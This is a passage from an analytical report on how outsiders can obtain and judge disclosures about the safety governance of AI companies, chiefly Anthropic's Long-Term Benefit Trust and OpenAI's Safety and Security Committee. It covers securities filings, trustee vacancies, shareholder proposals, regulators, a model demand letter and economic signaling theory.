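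Form 8-K also does not require a company to report a decision not to renominate a director at the end of a term. Shareholders still find out before they vote, because the next proxy statement lists the nominees. The gap matters more for Anthropic's trustees, who serve one-year terms and are not elected by shareholders. Letting a term expire would be the least conspicuous way to remove a difficult trustee. A notice requirement for trustees should therefore cover terms that end without renewal and require disclosure of whether the trustee wanted to stay.

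Willison (2026) gives an example of a change that an unlisted company can make with little publicity. Anthropic's 2021 certificate committed it to developing AI "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions replace this with "for the long term benefit of humanity". This sentence defines the public benefit that the directors must weigh, although the new wording may well be an improvement, and most readers would struggle to name a decision that only one of the phrases permits. Willison learned of the change from copies that someone else obtained from the State of Delaware. Once listed, Anthropic would have to put such an amendment before its shareholders in a proxy statement.

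### Where the rules stop

The departure notice covers directors and certain senior officers. Anthropic's trustees are neither, so all of them could resign on the same day without clearly triggering a Form 8-K. The company might file one voluntarily if it decided that investors would want to know. loops points out that the trust itself does not have to make any public filings.

The trust agreement is not part of the charter or bylaws, so the notice for changes to those documents does not cover it. Other items on the form cover important contracts and changes to shareholders' rights, and might apply to a large amendment. Anthropic's lawyers would have to decide whether a change was important enough. A promise to announce every amendment, with the old and new text side by side, would remove the need for that decision.

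Listing rules also exempt a "controlled company" from needing a majority of independent directors or independent pay and nominating committees. Nasdaq defines this as a company where an individual, a group or another company holds more than half the voting power for electing directors. The reasoning is that a shareholder with majority control can protect its own interests. The audit committee must still be independent, as at every listed company. No exchange requires a company to have a safety committee, or sets a comparable minimum for those that exist.

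Anthropic describes itself in its filing as a controlled company. That status would let founders sit on its nominating committee, which, according to Head Topics, they are expected to control. The SEC's rules still require Anthropic to disclose which directors are independent. If it relies on the controlled-company exemption, it must also say so and explain why it qualifies. If it qualifies because the trust elects most of the board, it will have to describe the trust as holding that power. Readers can then compare that description with the clause on the disputed seventh seat.

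The proxy rules don't apply to OpenAI while it remains unlisted. But the OpenAI Foundation, as a nonprofit, has to file a public Form 990 with the US tax authority every year. The form covers the number of directors, how many are independent, each director's pay and weekly hours of work for the Foundation, and any significant changes to its governing documents. This gives outsiders more routine information about the Foundation's board than they get about Anthropic's trustees.

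However, with the usual extension, a nonprofit can file Form 990 more than ten months after the year ends. The form also has no line for what a safety committee did. The Foundation could fix both problems by publishing the committee's attendance, membership and activities soon after the year ends.

### Delaware's report on public benefit

As Delaware public benefit corporations, Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial company have a reporting duty that ordinary companies do not. At least every two years, they must give their stockholders a statement on how they have promoted their public benefit and the interests of the people they affect. The statement must include the board's objectives, the standards the board adopted to measure progress, factual information based on those standards, and an assessment of whether the company succeeded.

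The directors choose the target and the measure, then assess the result themselves. The law does not require an outside standard or auditor, and the company can send the statement to stockholders without publishing it. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, experts make a similar complaint about Anthropic's filing, saying the company has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society.

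The statement can also omit governance bodies. A company that chose publishing safety research as its objective could count its papers, report success and satisfy Delaware's requirement in a year when its trustees never met. Delaware allows a company's charter or bylaws to require more frequent statements, their publication, or the use of an outside standard. Campaigners could ask Anthropic or OpenAI to adopt all three and to add a section on the governance body. Putting these duties in the charter would make them harder to drop than promises on a website.

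Some evidence suggests that companies neglect reports like these when nobody checks. In *An Early Report on Benefit Reports* (2015), J. Haskell Murray, a professor of business law, found that most of the early benefit corporations in his sample had not published the reports that state laws required. Benefit corporations are close relatives of Delaware's PBCs, but most at the time were small private businesses, and some may not have known about the duty. A company with Anthropic's lawyers is unlikely to forget, so a more realistic worry is a report that meets the legal minimum and reveals little.

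Few listed companies offer a precedent. Boston 25 News names the eyewear company Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software company Veeva Systems, all much smaller than Anthropic. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) notes that Anthropic is set to become the most valuable company with this legal status. Anthropic's first few reports may therefore set the pattern for other companies, including OpenAI.

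Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Boston 25 News that the real test comes when "the question of public benefit becomes costly". That suggests the annual governance report should list the decisions in which the company gave up significant revenue or time for its public benefit, and who made each one. An empty list could mean that no such conflict arose, or that the company resolved every conflict in favour of revenue.

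### How to read the trust's own commentary

Anthropic's 2026 Public Benefit Report closes with a commentary from the trust, the natural place for the trustees to account for their own work. Anyone assessing the commentary should separate its records of what the trustees did from their opinions of the company, because only the records are evidence that the trust uses its powers.

Anthropic (2026) announced on 21 January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar had joined the trust. The announcement is good practice because it mixes annual reporting with prompt notice of a change. The table compares it with the proxy rules.

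| Line | What the announcement discloses | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Selection | Existing trustees choose new ones "in consultation with Anthropic" | Who proposed Cuéllar, and whether Anthropic raised objections to him or anyone else |
| Independence | Trustees have no financial stake; Cuéllar's outside posts, including chairing the Hewlett Foundation's board | Whether the trustees considered any of these posts a possible conflict |
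| Expertise | Law, government and AI policy, including co-leading California's working group on frontier models | What technical expertise in AI safety the trust had |
| Departures | Kanika Bahl and Zachary Robinson "have concluded their terms" | The dates, and whether either wanted to continue |
| Size | Nothing | The number of trustees who remained |
| Actions | The trust appointed Jay Kreps and Reed Hastings to the board | Any advice the trustees gave, and what the company did about it |

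Much of the rest is praise. Bahl was impressed by how seriously Anthropic's leaders take safety, and Robinson wrote that he admired their commitment. These opinions have some value because both men had watched the company from inside for more than two years and had no shares in it. But people rarely criticise an organisation in its own announcement of their departure, so the praise is weak evidence.

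In an annual commentary, the trustees should at a minimum state how often they met, which director appointments they considered, what information the company refused them, and how long any seat was empty. It would be unfair to expect meeting counts in a short announcement about a new trustee.

The trustees should also describe their advice. Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that, according to Anthropic's filing, the trustees have no authority over day-to-day management or strategy. They influence the company by choosing directors and giving advice. Outsiders can usually see the appointments, but they can't see the advice unless the trustees or the company disclose it. The trustees could report the subject of each important recommendation and whether the company followed it, using the fields of the decision record. Some topics would need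 to stay confidential for a year. If the commentary gives no examples of advice, readers have no reason to think the trust has influence beyond its appointments.

### Three years of empty seats

Anthropic designed its trust for five trustees. It seems to have had that many only for the first few months.

| Date | Change | Trustees afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | Anthropic appoints the first trustees | 5 |
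| December 2023 | Jason Matheny leaves | 4 |
| April 2024 | Paul Christiano leaves | 3 |
| June 2025 | Richard Fontaine joins | 4 |
| January 2026 | Anthropic announces that Cuéllar has joined, and that Bahl and Robinson have left | 3 |
| July 2026 | Ben Bernanke joins | 4, or 3 if Cuéllar had already left |
| October 2026 | Christopher Stubbs joins | Apparently 4 |

When Matheny and Christiano left, Anthropic wrote that the trustees would elect replacements "in due course", according to an update to *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. The first new trustee joined about 18 months after Matheny's departure. The trust had only three members for 14 of those months.

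The last two rows of the table are uncertain because it is unclear whether Cuéllar is still a trustee. UA.News' *Astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust*, which relays a report in Fortune, describes Stubbs as filling one of two vacant positions and names the other trustees as Neil Buddy Shah, Fontaine and Bernanke. With five seats and two vacancies, those three would have been the whole trust before Stubbs joined, so Cuéllar seems to have left within nine months of his appointment. The article may have miscounted, and if he did leave, he may have had an ordinary reason. But readers should not have to infer from a count of vacancies whether a former judge of California's Supreme Court still helps to choose most of Anthropic's board.

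Anthropic lists its current trustees and directors on a standing web page, which the same critical post welcomed as a way to learn of changes quickly. But if the company replaces one name with another, the page does not show when the seat fell vacant or for how long. A register that also lists former members, with each member's start and end dates, would solve this with almost no effort.

If a simple majority of sitting trustees can replace a director, a full trust needs three people to agree, while a trust of three needs only two. Each remaining trustee then has more influence, and the company has fewer people to persuade. A smaller trust also has room for fewer kinds of expertise. The quorum clause in the trust agreement should show whether the trustees can no longer act below a certain number.

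Vacancies on the board can matter even more. In a post that Popular AI reproduces, Anthropic announced on 14 April 2026 that the trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan. His appointment gave the trust's directors four of the seven seats. Kreps resigned on 22 May, ending that majority after 38 days. The seat was still empty when loops wrote on 7 October, 138 days later.

Those months included the summer's security incidents and some of Anthropic's training pauses. With the seat empty, the trust's directors could not have outvoted the others on how to handle these events. The April claim that the trust had appointed a majority of the board was out of date the whole time, and anyone relying on it would have assumed they could. The vacancy may have made no difference, since nobody has reported a split vote.

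If Anthropic had been a listed company in May, it would have had to announce the resignation by Friday 29 May. Kreps announced it himself on LinkedIn, but outsiders had no notice from the company that the trust's directors no longer held a majority. In a good notice, the company would state how many directors each group had elected before and after the change, and who would break a tie in the meantime.

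Several of these departures resulted from the kind of outside work that makes trustees and directors useful. Matheny left to avoid possible conflicts with the policy work of the RAND Corporation, the research institute he ran. Christiano left for a post at the US government's AI Safety Institute. loops presumes that Kreps also resigned because of a conflict of interest. These departures aren't suspicious, but a body that recruits prominent people will keep losing them this way, so the trustees should expect vacancies and have candidates in mind. The annual report should list members' outside roles so that readers can see which conflicts might cause the next departure.

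A notice requirement could make the body announce a vacancy within four business days, the same limit that applies to directors, and publish a one-line update every three months until someone takes the seat. It need not set a deadline for filling the seat, which companies could object would push trustees into hasty appointments. The updates would help the public distinguish a long search for a good candidate from neglect.

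### A model report

The governance body should write most of the report, because the company has an interest in making its overseers look effective. The company should supply the facts it controls, such as delivery dates, and reply separately where it disagrees. Both should publish the report within three months of the end of the year. The report should cover the same twelve months each time so that nobody can choose a flattering period.

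The list of contents below fits on one page, but the report might run to ten or fifteen pages in a quiet year. A body with nothing to report under a heading should keep the heading and write "none" under it.

| Part | Contents | Who writes it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Powers | Links to the governing documents in force; every change during the year, with old and new text; the votes others need to overrule the body | Company |
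| 2. Members | Names, term dates, expertise, outside roles and pay; who proposed and who elected each member | Body |
| 3. Vacancies | Every empty seat on the body and on the board, with the dates it opened and closed; the number of sitting directors each group had elected at the end of each month | Body |
| 4. Meetings | Number of formal meetings; each member's attendance; meetings held without executives | Body |
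| 5. Information | Requests made, answered and refused; when the body received the full safety report for each major release | Body and company |
| 6. Resources | Budget, staff, and days of outside expert work | Body |
| 7. Decisions and advice | Summary of the decision records; important recommendations, and what the company did about each | Body |
| 8. Disagreements | Number of dissents and reservations; departures in which a disagreement played a part | Body |
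| 9. Costs accepted | Decisions in which the company gave up significant revenue or time for its public benefit, and who made them | Company |
| 10. Notices | Every notice of a change issued during the year, with the date of the event and the date of publication | Company |
| 11. Members' statement | Whether each member had the information, time and independence to do the job, with a signature | Each member |
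| 12. Company's reply | Any point in the report that the company disputes | Company |
| Appendix | Anything left out, with the reason and the date when the company or body will publish it | Body and company |

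## Choosing who can obtain the disclosure, and wording the demand

Most of the disclosures described so far are voluntary. Whether a company makes them depends partly on who asks, because the documents that an investor, an attorney general and a member of the public can each obtain differ, and they also vary by company.

At the end of 2026, investors have far more access to Anthropic than to OpenAI. Anthropic became a listed company on 19 November, as Stokel-Walker notes, and SpaceX, which owns xAI, has been one since June. OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June, but Sam Altman has since ruled one out for 2026 (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). He said he was happy to do the necessary safety work "as a private company" (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026, *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*). But a charity controls OpenAI,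 so state attorneys general have powers over it that they do not have over Anthropic.

| Channel | Companies it reaches | What it can yield | How a refusal shows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Securities filings | Anthropic, Alphabet, Meta, SpaceX | Charter, bylaws, major contracts, facts about the board | A marked redaction, or a document missing from the exhibit list |
| Shareholder proposals | The same four | A shareholder vote on a request for a document or report | The company's stated reasons for leaving the proposal out, or the board's argument against it |
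| Inspection of company records | Delaware corporations, at the request of their own stockholders | Minutes and board papers | A lawsuit in Delaware's Court of Chancery |
| State attorneys general | OpenAI, through its Foundation; other developers, under state AI laws | Settlement terms | Often invisible unless the office sues |
| Nonprofit tax filings | The OpenAI Foundation | Form 990 and the application for tax exemption | A late form, or a vague answer on it |
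| Litigation | Any company that someone has grounds to sue | Testimony, emails, internal records | Sealed filings and objections on the court's docket |
| Legislatures | Any company | Written answers, testimony, subpoenaed documents | An unanswered letter that the legislator can publish |
| Public letters | Any company | Whatever the company chooses to give | Silence |

### What investors can obtain

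Securities filings are the easiest place to start because anyone can read them. SEC staff also review a draft prospectus and question the company about anything unclear. The SEC publishes the questions and replies at least 20 business days after the review ends, so Anthropic's should begin to appear around mid-December 2026. If the staff asked who can remove the seventh director, or how shareholders can end the trust, the answers may be in those letters.

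OpenAI's confidential draft presumably contains similar information, but the SEC will not publish it unless OpenAI goes ahead with a listing. Campaigners would do better to request the underlying documents, such as the commercial company's bylaws and the safety committee's charter, than the draft's governance section. OpenAI could fairly object to releasing that section now, since securities law limits how it can promote a share sale before filing publicly, but the underlying documents are not promotional. Campaigners don't need to demand the commercial company's certificate of incorporation, because anyone can buy it from the State of Delaware.

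A shareholder proposal puts a request to a vote of all shareholders. Under the SEC's Rule 14a-8, a qualifying shareholder can make the company print a proposal of up to 500 words in its own proxy statement. To qualify, a shareholder must have held $25,000 of voting stock for one year, $15,000 for two years or $2,000 for three. People who bought Anthropic shares at the listing cannot meet the one-year requirement until November 2027, so their first realistic chance is the annual meeting in 2028. Long-standing shareholders of Alphabet and Meta can already submit proposals.

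The rule may not last until then. The SEC (2026) proposed on 16 September to rescind it, arguing that it exceeds the agency's authority and intrudes on state law. The public has 60 days from official publication to comment, and the SEC must then vote on a final version, so the rule still applied in late November. According to Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Rescinding The Federal Shareholder Proposal Rule* (2026), without the rule shareholders could still raise a proposal at a meeting, but would generally have to prepare and distribute their own proxy materials unless state law or the company's charter or bylaws gave them a right to use the company's. Few campaign groups could afford that. Anyone negotiating with Anthropic should consider asking for a bylaw that preserves the current right.

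SEC staff have already stopped reviewing companies' decisions to leave out shareholder proposals. A company that wants to leave out a proposal must notify the SEC, and used to ask the staff to confirm that they would not object. The Congressional Research Service (2026) describes the staff's replies as non-binding but important in deciding which proposals reached a vote. The staff stopped giving substantive answers to most requests in November 2025. Keel, May and colleagues (2026) report in *SEC Completes Its Exit from Rule 14a-8 Review* that the staff stopped responding altogether on 14 August 2026.

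Even so, companies had included 66% of known shareholder proposals by mid-June 2026, up from 59% a year earlier, according to IR Impact's *SEC steps back as proxy referee* (2026). But a shareholder who disagrees with an exclusion now has little choice but to sue. Jones Day's *Shareholder Proposal Litigation Increases Following the SEC's Revised Rule 14a-8 Process* (2026) counts five such lawsuits in a single month, compared with fewer than 30 in the previous 50 years. In one of them, New York City's pension fund for public employees sued AT&T for excluding a proposal on workforce data, and the parties settled.

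Even a proposal that reaches a vote will probably lose. About 7% of those voted on in 2026 won a majority, down from 14% in 2025, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The 2026 Proxy Season* (2026). The winning proposals were overwhelmingly about corporate governance, which is mildly encouraging for a request to publish a committee's charter.

At Anthropic, a proposal that the founders oppose cannot win, because their 50.1% also applies to shareholder proposals, as The Standard reports. The vote can still show how much support the proposal has among other shareholders. Together with their own Class A stock, the founders have about 61.3% of general votes, which leaves about 38.7% for everyone else. If every share votes and the founders all oppose a proposal, 20% support overall means that just over half of the other votes were in favour. A campaigner should publish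 the level of support among non-founder votes, because a headline of "80% against" would suggest that outside investors had rejected the idea.

Delaware law also lets stockholders inspect a corporation's records. Stockholders used this right to obtain board papers from Blue Bell and Boeing. A stockholder needs only one share, but must have a proper purpose connected with the investment. Someone who suspects wrongdoing must show a credible basis for the suspicion. Wanting to know whether a safety committee works would not be enough.

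In March 2025 Delaware narrowed this right. In most cases stockholders can now obtain only certain formal records, including the charter, the bylaws, minutes of board and committee meetings, papers given to directors for those meetings, and questionnaires about directors' independence. To get anything more, such as emails, a stockholder must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the specific records are essential. Boeing's shareholders would probably not obtain 44,000 documents today. The Blue Bell case would fare better because it relied heavily on what was missing from the minutes, which stockholders can still inspect.

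The company can insist on confidentiality, so the public usually learns what the papers contain only if the stockholder sues. The Delaware right also doesn't cover every company. SpaceX moved its incorporation in 2024 to Texas, where stockholders must have held shares for six months or own at least 5% to inspect records. OpenAI's commercial company is in Delaware, but its employees and investors may have signed away their inspection rights, as holders of private stock often do. The right doesn't extend to papers that only Anthropic's trustees hold, because the trust is not a corporation.

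### Attorneys general, courts and legislators

The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise charities, so they can demand internal documents from the OpenAI Foundation and make their consent to a deal depend on the response. Outsiders can influence which questions they ask. In April 2025, Not For Private Gain (2025) addressed its open letter against OpenAI's restructuring to the two attorneys general rather than the company. The following month, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the business. It said it had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to both offices. On 15 May, OpenAI (2025) sent California's attorney general a written defence of its plans so that the office would have "an accurate record".

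The main drawback of this channel is that much of the exchange happens in private. Public-records laws often exempt investigative files, and an attorney general may settle on terms that leave a campaigner's best questions unanswered. It helps to ask the office from the outset to publish any agreement it reaches, as California's did.

Tax filings are slower, but the charity must give anyone who asks a copy of its last three Forms 990 and its application for tax exemption. The OpenAI Foundation's form for 2025, the year of the restructuring, was due by mid-November 2026 even with the usual extension, so a drafter should request it now.

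Lawsuits have produced the most revealing evidence about OpenAI so far. Zico Kolter's testimony that his committee had twice requested a delay and Ilya Sutskever's account of his memo both came from Elon Musk's case. But most campaigners have no grounds to sue. Delaware allows stockholders to enforce a public benefit corporation's duty to balance its different interests only if they hold at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. A medium-sized pension fund could therefore meet the test at Anthropic on its own, which would have been almost impossible before the listing.

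Legislators can question any company, listed or not. In July 2024 five US senators, led by Brian Schatz, sent Altman numbered questions about OpenAI's safety work and its treatment of departing employees, with a deadline in August, and the company replied in writing. Members of the public, most of whom can't subpoena a chief executive, can draft questions for someone with that power.

### The August 2025 letter to OpenAI

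On 4 August 2025, more than 100 signatories published an open letter asking OpenAI seven questions about its restructuring. Three months earlier, OpenAI had promised that the nonprofit would stay in control, but had given few details. Not For Private Gain had argued in a follow-up to its April letter that control would not be enough. The existing operating agreement gave directors a primary duty to put the charitable mission first, but the new company's directors would have that duty only if its certificate of incorporation imposed it.

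Not For Private Gain organised the August letter with The Midas Project, a watchdog group, and EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 California philanthropic, labour and nonprofit organisations. The signatories included more than 50 professors and nine former members of OpenAI's team, according to Encode (2025), a youth-led advocacy group whose general counsel helped lead the writing of Not For Private Gain. Among the signatories were the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton and Oliver Hart, the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the actor Stephen Fry. Futurism's *Demand and Deliver* also names the former OpenAI researcher Jacob Hilton and the former director Helen Toner.

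OpenAI does not appear to have published a point-by-point reply. Some answers became public twelve weeks later, when the company settled with California and Delaware.

| Subject of the question | What the public had learned by the end of October 2025 | Source of the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal duty to put the mission first | The duty applies to safety and security decisions, but not to every business decision | Attorneys general |
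| Whether the nonprofit would lose power | It can appoint and remove every director of the business | Attorneys general |
| Directors' financial conflicts | The safety committee's chair would sit only on the nonprofit's board; no full list of directors' personal stakes | Attorneys general, in part |
| Caps on investors' profits | Ordinary shares replaced the capped ones | OpenAI, which had announced this in May |
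| Commercialising artificial general intelligence (AGI) | Microsoft keeps rights to some OpenAI technology even after AGI | OpenAI and Microsoft |
| Commitment to OpenAI's 2018 charter, including its pledge to stop competing with a safer project close to AGI | No clear answer on whether anyone could enforce the pledge | None |
| The operating agreement between the nonprofit and the business | Neither attorney general published it with the settlement | None |

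The letter probably did little to produce these answers, since both offices had been examining OpenAI's plans for months before it appeared. Its main value was as a public list that anyone could check the settlement against.

The wording also made it easy for OpenAI to stay silent. Several of the questions asked about future intentions, which a company can answer with a reassuring sentence. The request about the operating agreement was stronger because it concerned an existing document that OpenAI could either release or withhold. Encode's announcement set no deadline for answers, so journalists had no date on which they could report that OpenAI had refused.

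In the weeks around the letter, OpenAI's lawyers used Musk's lawsuit to subpoena several nonprofits critical of the company, including Encode and The Midas Project. Some of the letter's organisers were among those subpoenaed. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said in October 2025 that a sheriff's deputy had brought a subpoena to his home seeking his private messages about OpenAI. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company wanted to know who was funding its critics, because Encode had supported Musk's side in court. Encode denied taking money from Musk. Although the subpoenas were formally part of the lawsuit and not a reply to the letter, a group planning a similar campaign should get legal advice early and assume that OpenAI's lawyers may one day read its emails.

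### What AI laws and the White House accord require

AI laws partly make up for OpenAI's absence from the stock market because they also apply to private companies, but these laws contain little about governance bodies.

| Source | What it requires about internal governance | What can stay undisclosed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act), in force since January 2026 | A large developer must publish a safety framework that describes its internal governance practices, and review it every year | Who can stop a release, how they voted, whether they met |
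| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A similar published framework, and registration with the state | Much the same |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Appears to add outside audits of whether a developer follows its framework; check the final text | Possibly the governance body's own decisions |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Companies that sign must assign oversight of the most serious risks to a board committee or independent body, and give it adequate resources | Most of the detail, which goes to the EU's AI Office; the public may get only a summary |
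| White House accord, September 2026 | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported | Potentially everything the auditor and committee find, since nobody can enforce the accord in court |

SB 53 is the most useful of these to a drafter because it forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, or about whether they follow their own framework. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Campaigners could therefore ask OpenAI and Anthropic to describe in their frameworks exactly what the committee or trust can do. If a claim that had appeared only in a blog post were moved into the framework, California could act on it if it were materially false or misleading. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so it would mainly deter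 exaggeration that the company should have noticed.

The EU code offers a more limited way to obtain the disclosure. A company that follows the code must already have decided which body oversees serious risks and what resources that body has, so publishing the paragraphs that describe those decisions would take little work. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and xAI signed its safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, so this request would not work there.

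The accord may be useful in a different way, because six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, have now publicly accepted that a board committee should be part of AI safety. Each can reasonably expect to be asked who sits on the committee and what it can stop.

### Answering the objections

Companies usually give three reasons for withholding documents. Each justifies withholding some material, so a good demand specifies in advance what the company may withhold instead of leaving it to decide.

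Trade secrecy is the weakest reason for withholding a governing document, since a competitor gains almost nothing from knowing who appoints a safety committee. If a document mixes governance terms with commercial ones, the company can redact narrowly and explain each redaction, following the model of SB 53. That law lets a developer remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from its published framework, but the developer must describe the nature of what it removed, justify the removal as far as it can without revealing the protected information, and keep the full text for five years.

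Security is a better reason to withhold text, at least until the company has fixed any weakness that a document would reveal. The demand should therefore let the company delay release until a fixed date. Security researchers often give a software maker 90 days to repair a flaw before they publish it, and a company could similarly publish the withheld text 90 days after the fix. Release should be automatic on that date unless the governance body, not management, votes to extend the delay, because a temporary delay can easily become permanent.

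Companies are less likely to mention legal liability in public, but it may worry their lawyers most. Shareholders and regulators can quote anything a company publishes. For some documents, such as minutes or records of a dispute between trustees and directors, the best solution is to have a trusted reader see the full text under a confidentiality agreement and publish only conclusions. In 2025 Anthropic did something similar when it let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, see material withheld from the public version of a risk report. METR then published its own review.

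The value of the arrangement depends on the terms of the agreement. The company and its critics should choose the reader together, and publish the agreement and the list of questions before the reading starts. The company may correct facts and remove secrets from the reader's report, but it should not be able to change or block a conclusion. The reader must be free to disclose that the company withheld a document. The file should normally exclude legal advice, because showing it to an outsider can remove the legal protection that keeps it confidential.

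With a trusted reader, the public still has to rely on one person's judgment, and that person may miss a clause that many hostile lawyers would have found. Publication is better for a trust agreement or committee charter. Anthropic's filing shows that publishing a trust agreement is feasible.

### Rewriting a vague demand

"Be transparent about oversight" is a poor demand because any company can claim to have met it by publishing a blog post. The version below, which a campaigner could send almost unchanged, asks OpenAI about the claim that its Safety and Security Committee can halt a release.

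> To the boards of the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI's commercial company: OpenAI has told the public that the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of an AI model. Within 30 days, please publish on a public web page the committee's charter, the part of the Foundation's bylaws that governs the committee, and any board resolution that defines its authority, in the versions in force on the date of this letter. If one of these does not exist, please confirm that in writing. You may remove personal contact details, technical security details and commercial prices, but please mark each gap and give a reason for it. Please do not remove any text on appointment, removal, voting, notice or amendment. If publishing a passage now would create a security risk, please give the date on which you will publish it. You will have complied if a reader can use the published text alone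 to answer five questions: (1) Who appoints and removes the committee's members? (2) Must a release wait for the committee's approval? (3) How many members must agree to halt one? (4) How long before a release must the committee receive the full safety report? (5) Who can change these rules, and must they announce the change? "The committee has no such right" is an acceptable answer to any of the five. We will publish this letter today and, on day 31, your reply or a note that we received none.

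The letter goes to both boards because either might otherwise reply that the other holds the documents. It specifies the versions in force on the date of the letter so that OpenAI cannot comply by sending an outdated charter, or by rewriting the charter and publishing only the new version. A thirty-day deadline is generous for documents that should already exist. A request for new material, such as a year's attendance figures, would need about 90 days.

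The five questions are the most important part of the demand because they should let two people who disagree about OpenAI still agree on whether it has met the demand. Without them, OpenAI could publish a twelve-page charter that omits the number of votes needed to halt a release, and the campaigner would have to argue about whether that counted. The line about acceptable answers also matters, because the company has no reason to be honest if every unwelcome answer is treated as a failure.

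For Anthropic, the letter should name the agreement that sets out what information the trustees can request, since the trust agreement itself is already public. The accompanying questions would be whether the trustees must receive safety reports without asking, how long before a launch they must receive them, and who decides when the company may refuse. A shareholder could later shorten the same text to 500 words and submit it as a proposal. Google DeepMind has made a smaller claim, so it would be enough to request its internal council's terms of reference, the members' names, and the title of whoever can overrule the council.

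If OpenAI does not answer by day 31, the campaigner should send the same letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and also ask whether each office holds a copy of the committee's charter and whether it would object to OpenAI publishing it. If neither office objects, OpenAI can't cite its regulators as a reason to keep the charter private.

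## Judging which disclosures are hard to fake

A company whose safety committee has no power can still publish the members' biographies, a mission statement and the number of meetings. Readers of its answers to a disclosure demand therefore need to look for hard-to-fake signals, meaning disclosures that such a company would find hard or impossible to produce. Economists have studied the same problem with job applicants, salesmen and managers, who all know more than the people they are trying to convince.

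### Why expense is not enough

An employer cannot see how productive a job applicant will be, but can see how much education the applicant has. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) shows when an employer can infer productivity from education. Education must be harder to get, counting money, time and effort together, for less productive applicants than for more productive ones. Otherwise all applicants make the same choice about education, however hard it is to get.

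In his example, some workers are worth 1 to the employer and others are worth 2. Reaching education level y costs each worker in the first group y and each worker in the second group y/2, and the education doesn't make anyone more productive. The employer pays 2 to anyone who reaches a required level and 1 to everyone else. Workers therefore get the education only if they would have more than 1 left after paying for it.

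| Required level | What a less productive worker keeps | What a more productive worker keeps | Who gets the education |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.75 | Both |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 | Only the more productive |
| 2.5 | −0.5 | 0.75 | Neither |

Only a requirement between 1 and 2 separates the productive workers from the others. A disclosure demand can likewise be too weak or too strong to separate companies. Every company will comply with a request for a mission statement, and even a company with a strong committee will refuse to release every internal email about safety, so neither response shows whether the committee has power. Within the useful range, a higher requirement burdens the productive workers more but gives the employer no extra information. A drafter should therefore ask for the smallest disclosure that a company with a powerless body could not match.

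The amount a company spends on a disclosure is a poor guide to its value. A 200-page governance report costs any company about the same. Publishing the clause that lets others overrule a trust costs almost nothing, but it is harder for a company to do if the clause is embarrassing.

Spence also noted that a characteristic can be informative about one kind of job and not another. Similarly, each disclosure is evidence about only some of the five conditions. A trust agreement, for example, can show that a power exists on paper but not that the trustees hear about launches in time.

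Michael Spence's "Job Market Signaling" distinguishes signals, which a job applicant can change, from "indices" such as age, which the applicant cannot. A company's history is close to an index. OpenAI can rewrite its safety committee's charter, but it cannot change what happened after its board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023. The people and rules have changed since then, so that history is only a partial guide to how the present committee would act.

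Job applicants in Spence's signaling model look for work too rarely to build a reputation for honesty. AI companies make disclosures every year, so a company caught making a false one would find it harder to persuade anyone with the next. That risk deters lying only if outsiders can detect false disclosures.

### When silence counts as bad news

Outsiders can sometimes learn from what a company does not publish. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, independently made this argument about sellers who know more about their products than buyers do.

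Suppose four AI companies each have a trust, and overruling it takes 90%, 75%, 60% and 51% of votes respectively. If all four keep quiet, outsiders can only assume the average, 69%. The companies at 90% and 75% would look better if they published, so they do. The average for the other two is 55.5%, so the company at 60% publishes as well. Only the company at 51% stays silent, and outsiders can infer that its figure is low. Economists call this unravelling. In Milgrom's version, buyers assume that any information a salesman withholds is unfavourable to his product.

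The argument requires that companies cannot safely lie. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* attributes this condition to anti-fraud laws strong enough to keep sellers truthful. Without such laws, the company at 51% would claim 90%. Securities law deters some false claims by listed companies, and California's SB 53 deters some by private ones.

Disclosure also has to take little money or effort, and the audience has to be suspicious enough to hold silence against a company, which audiences often aren't. In 1998 the US National Restaurant Association strongly opposed a rule that would make restaurants in Los Angeles County display their hygiene grades. If diners had already assumed that restaurants were dirty when they didn't share their inspection results, clean restaurants would have been advertising theirs, and the rule would have made little difference.

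The argument applies well to the size of the supermajority that could change Anthropic's trust under its 2023 design. The company clearly knew the figure and could easily have published it, so critics had reason to treat three years of silence as a bad sign. Anthropic eventually published the trust agreement in a filing that securities law required. Its publication therefore reveals little about the company's willingness to let outsiders check its claims, though the clauses are as informative as if the company had volunteered them.

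### When silence is ambiguous

*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) offers two theories of why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not affect the company's future earnings. One, now a standard objection to unravelling, is that outsiders may not know whether a manager has anything to disclose, so a manager with bad news can pass for one with no news.

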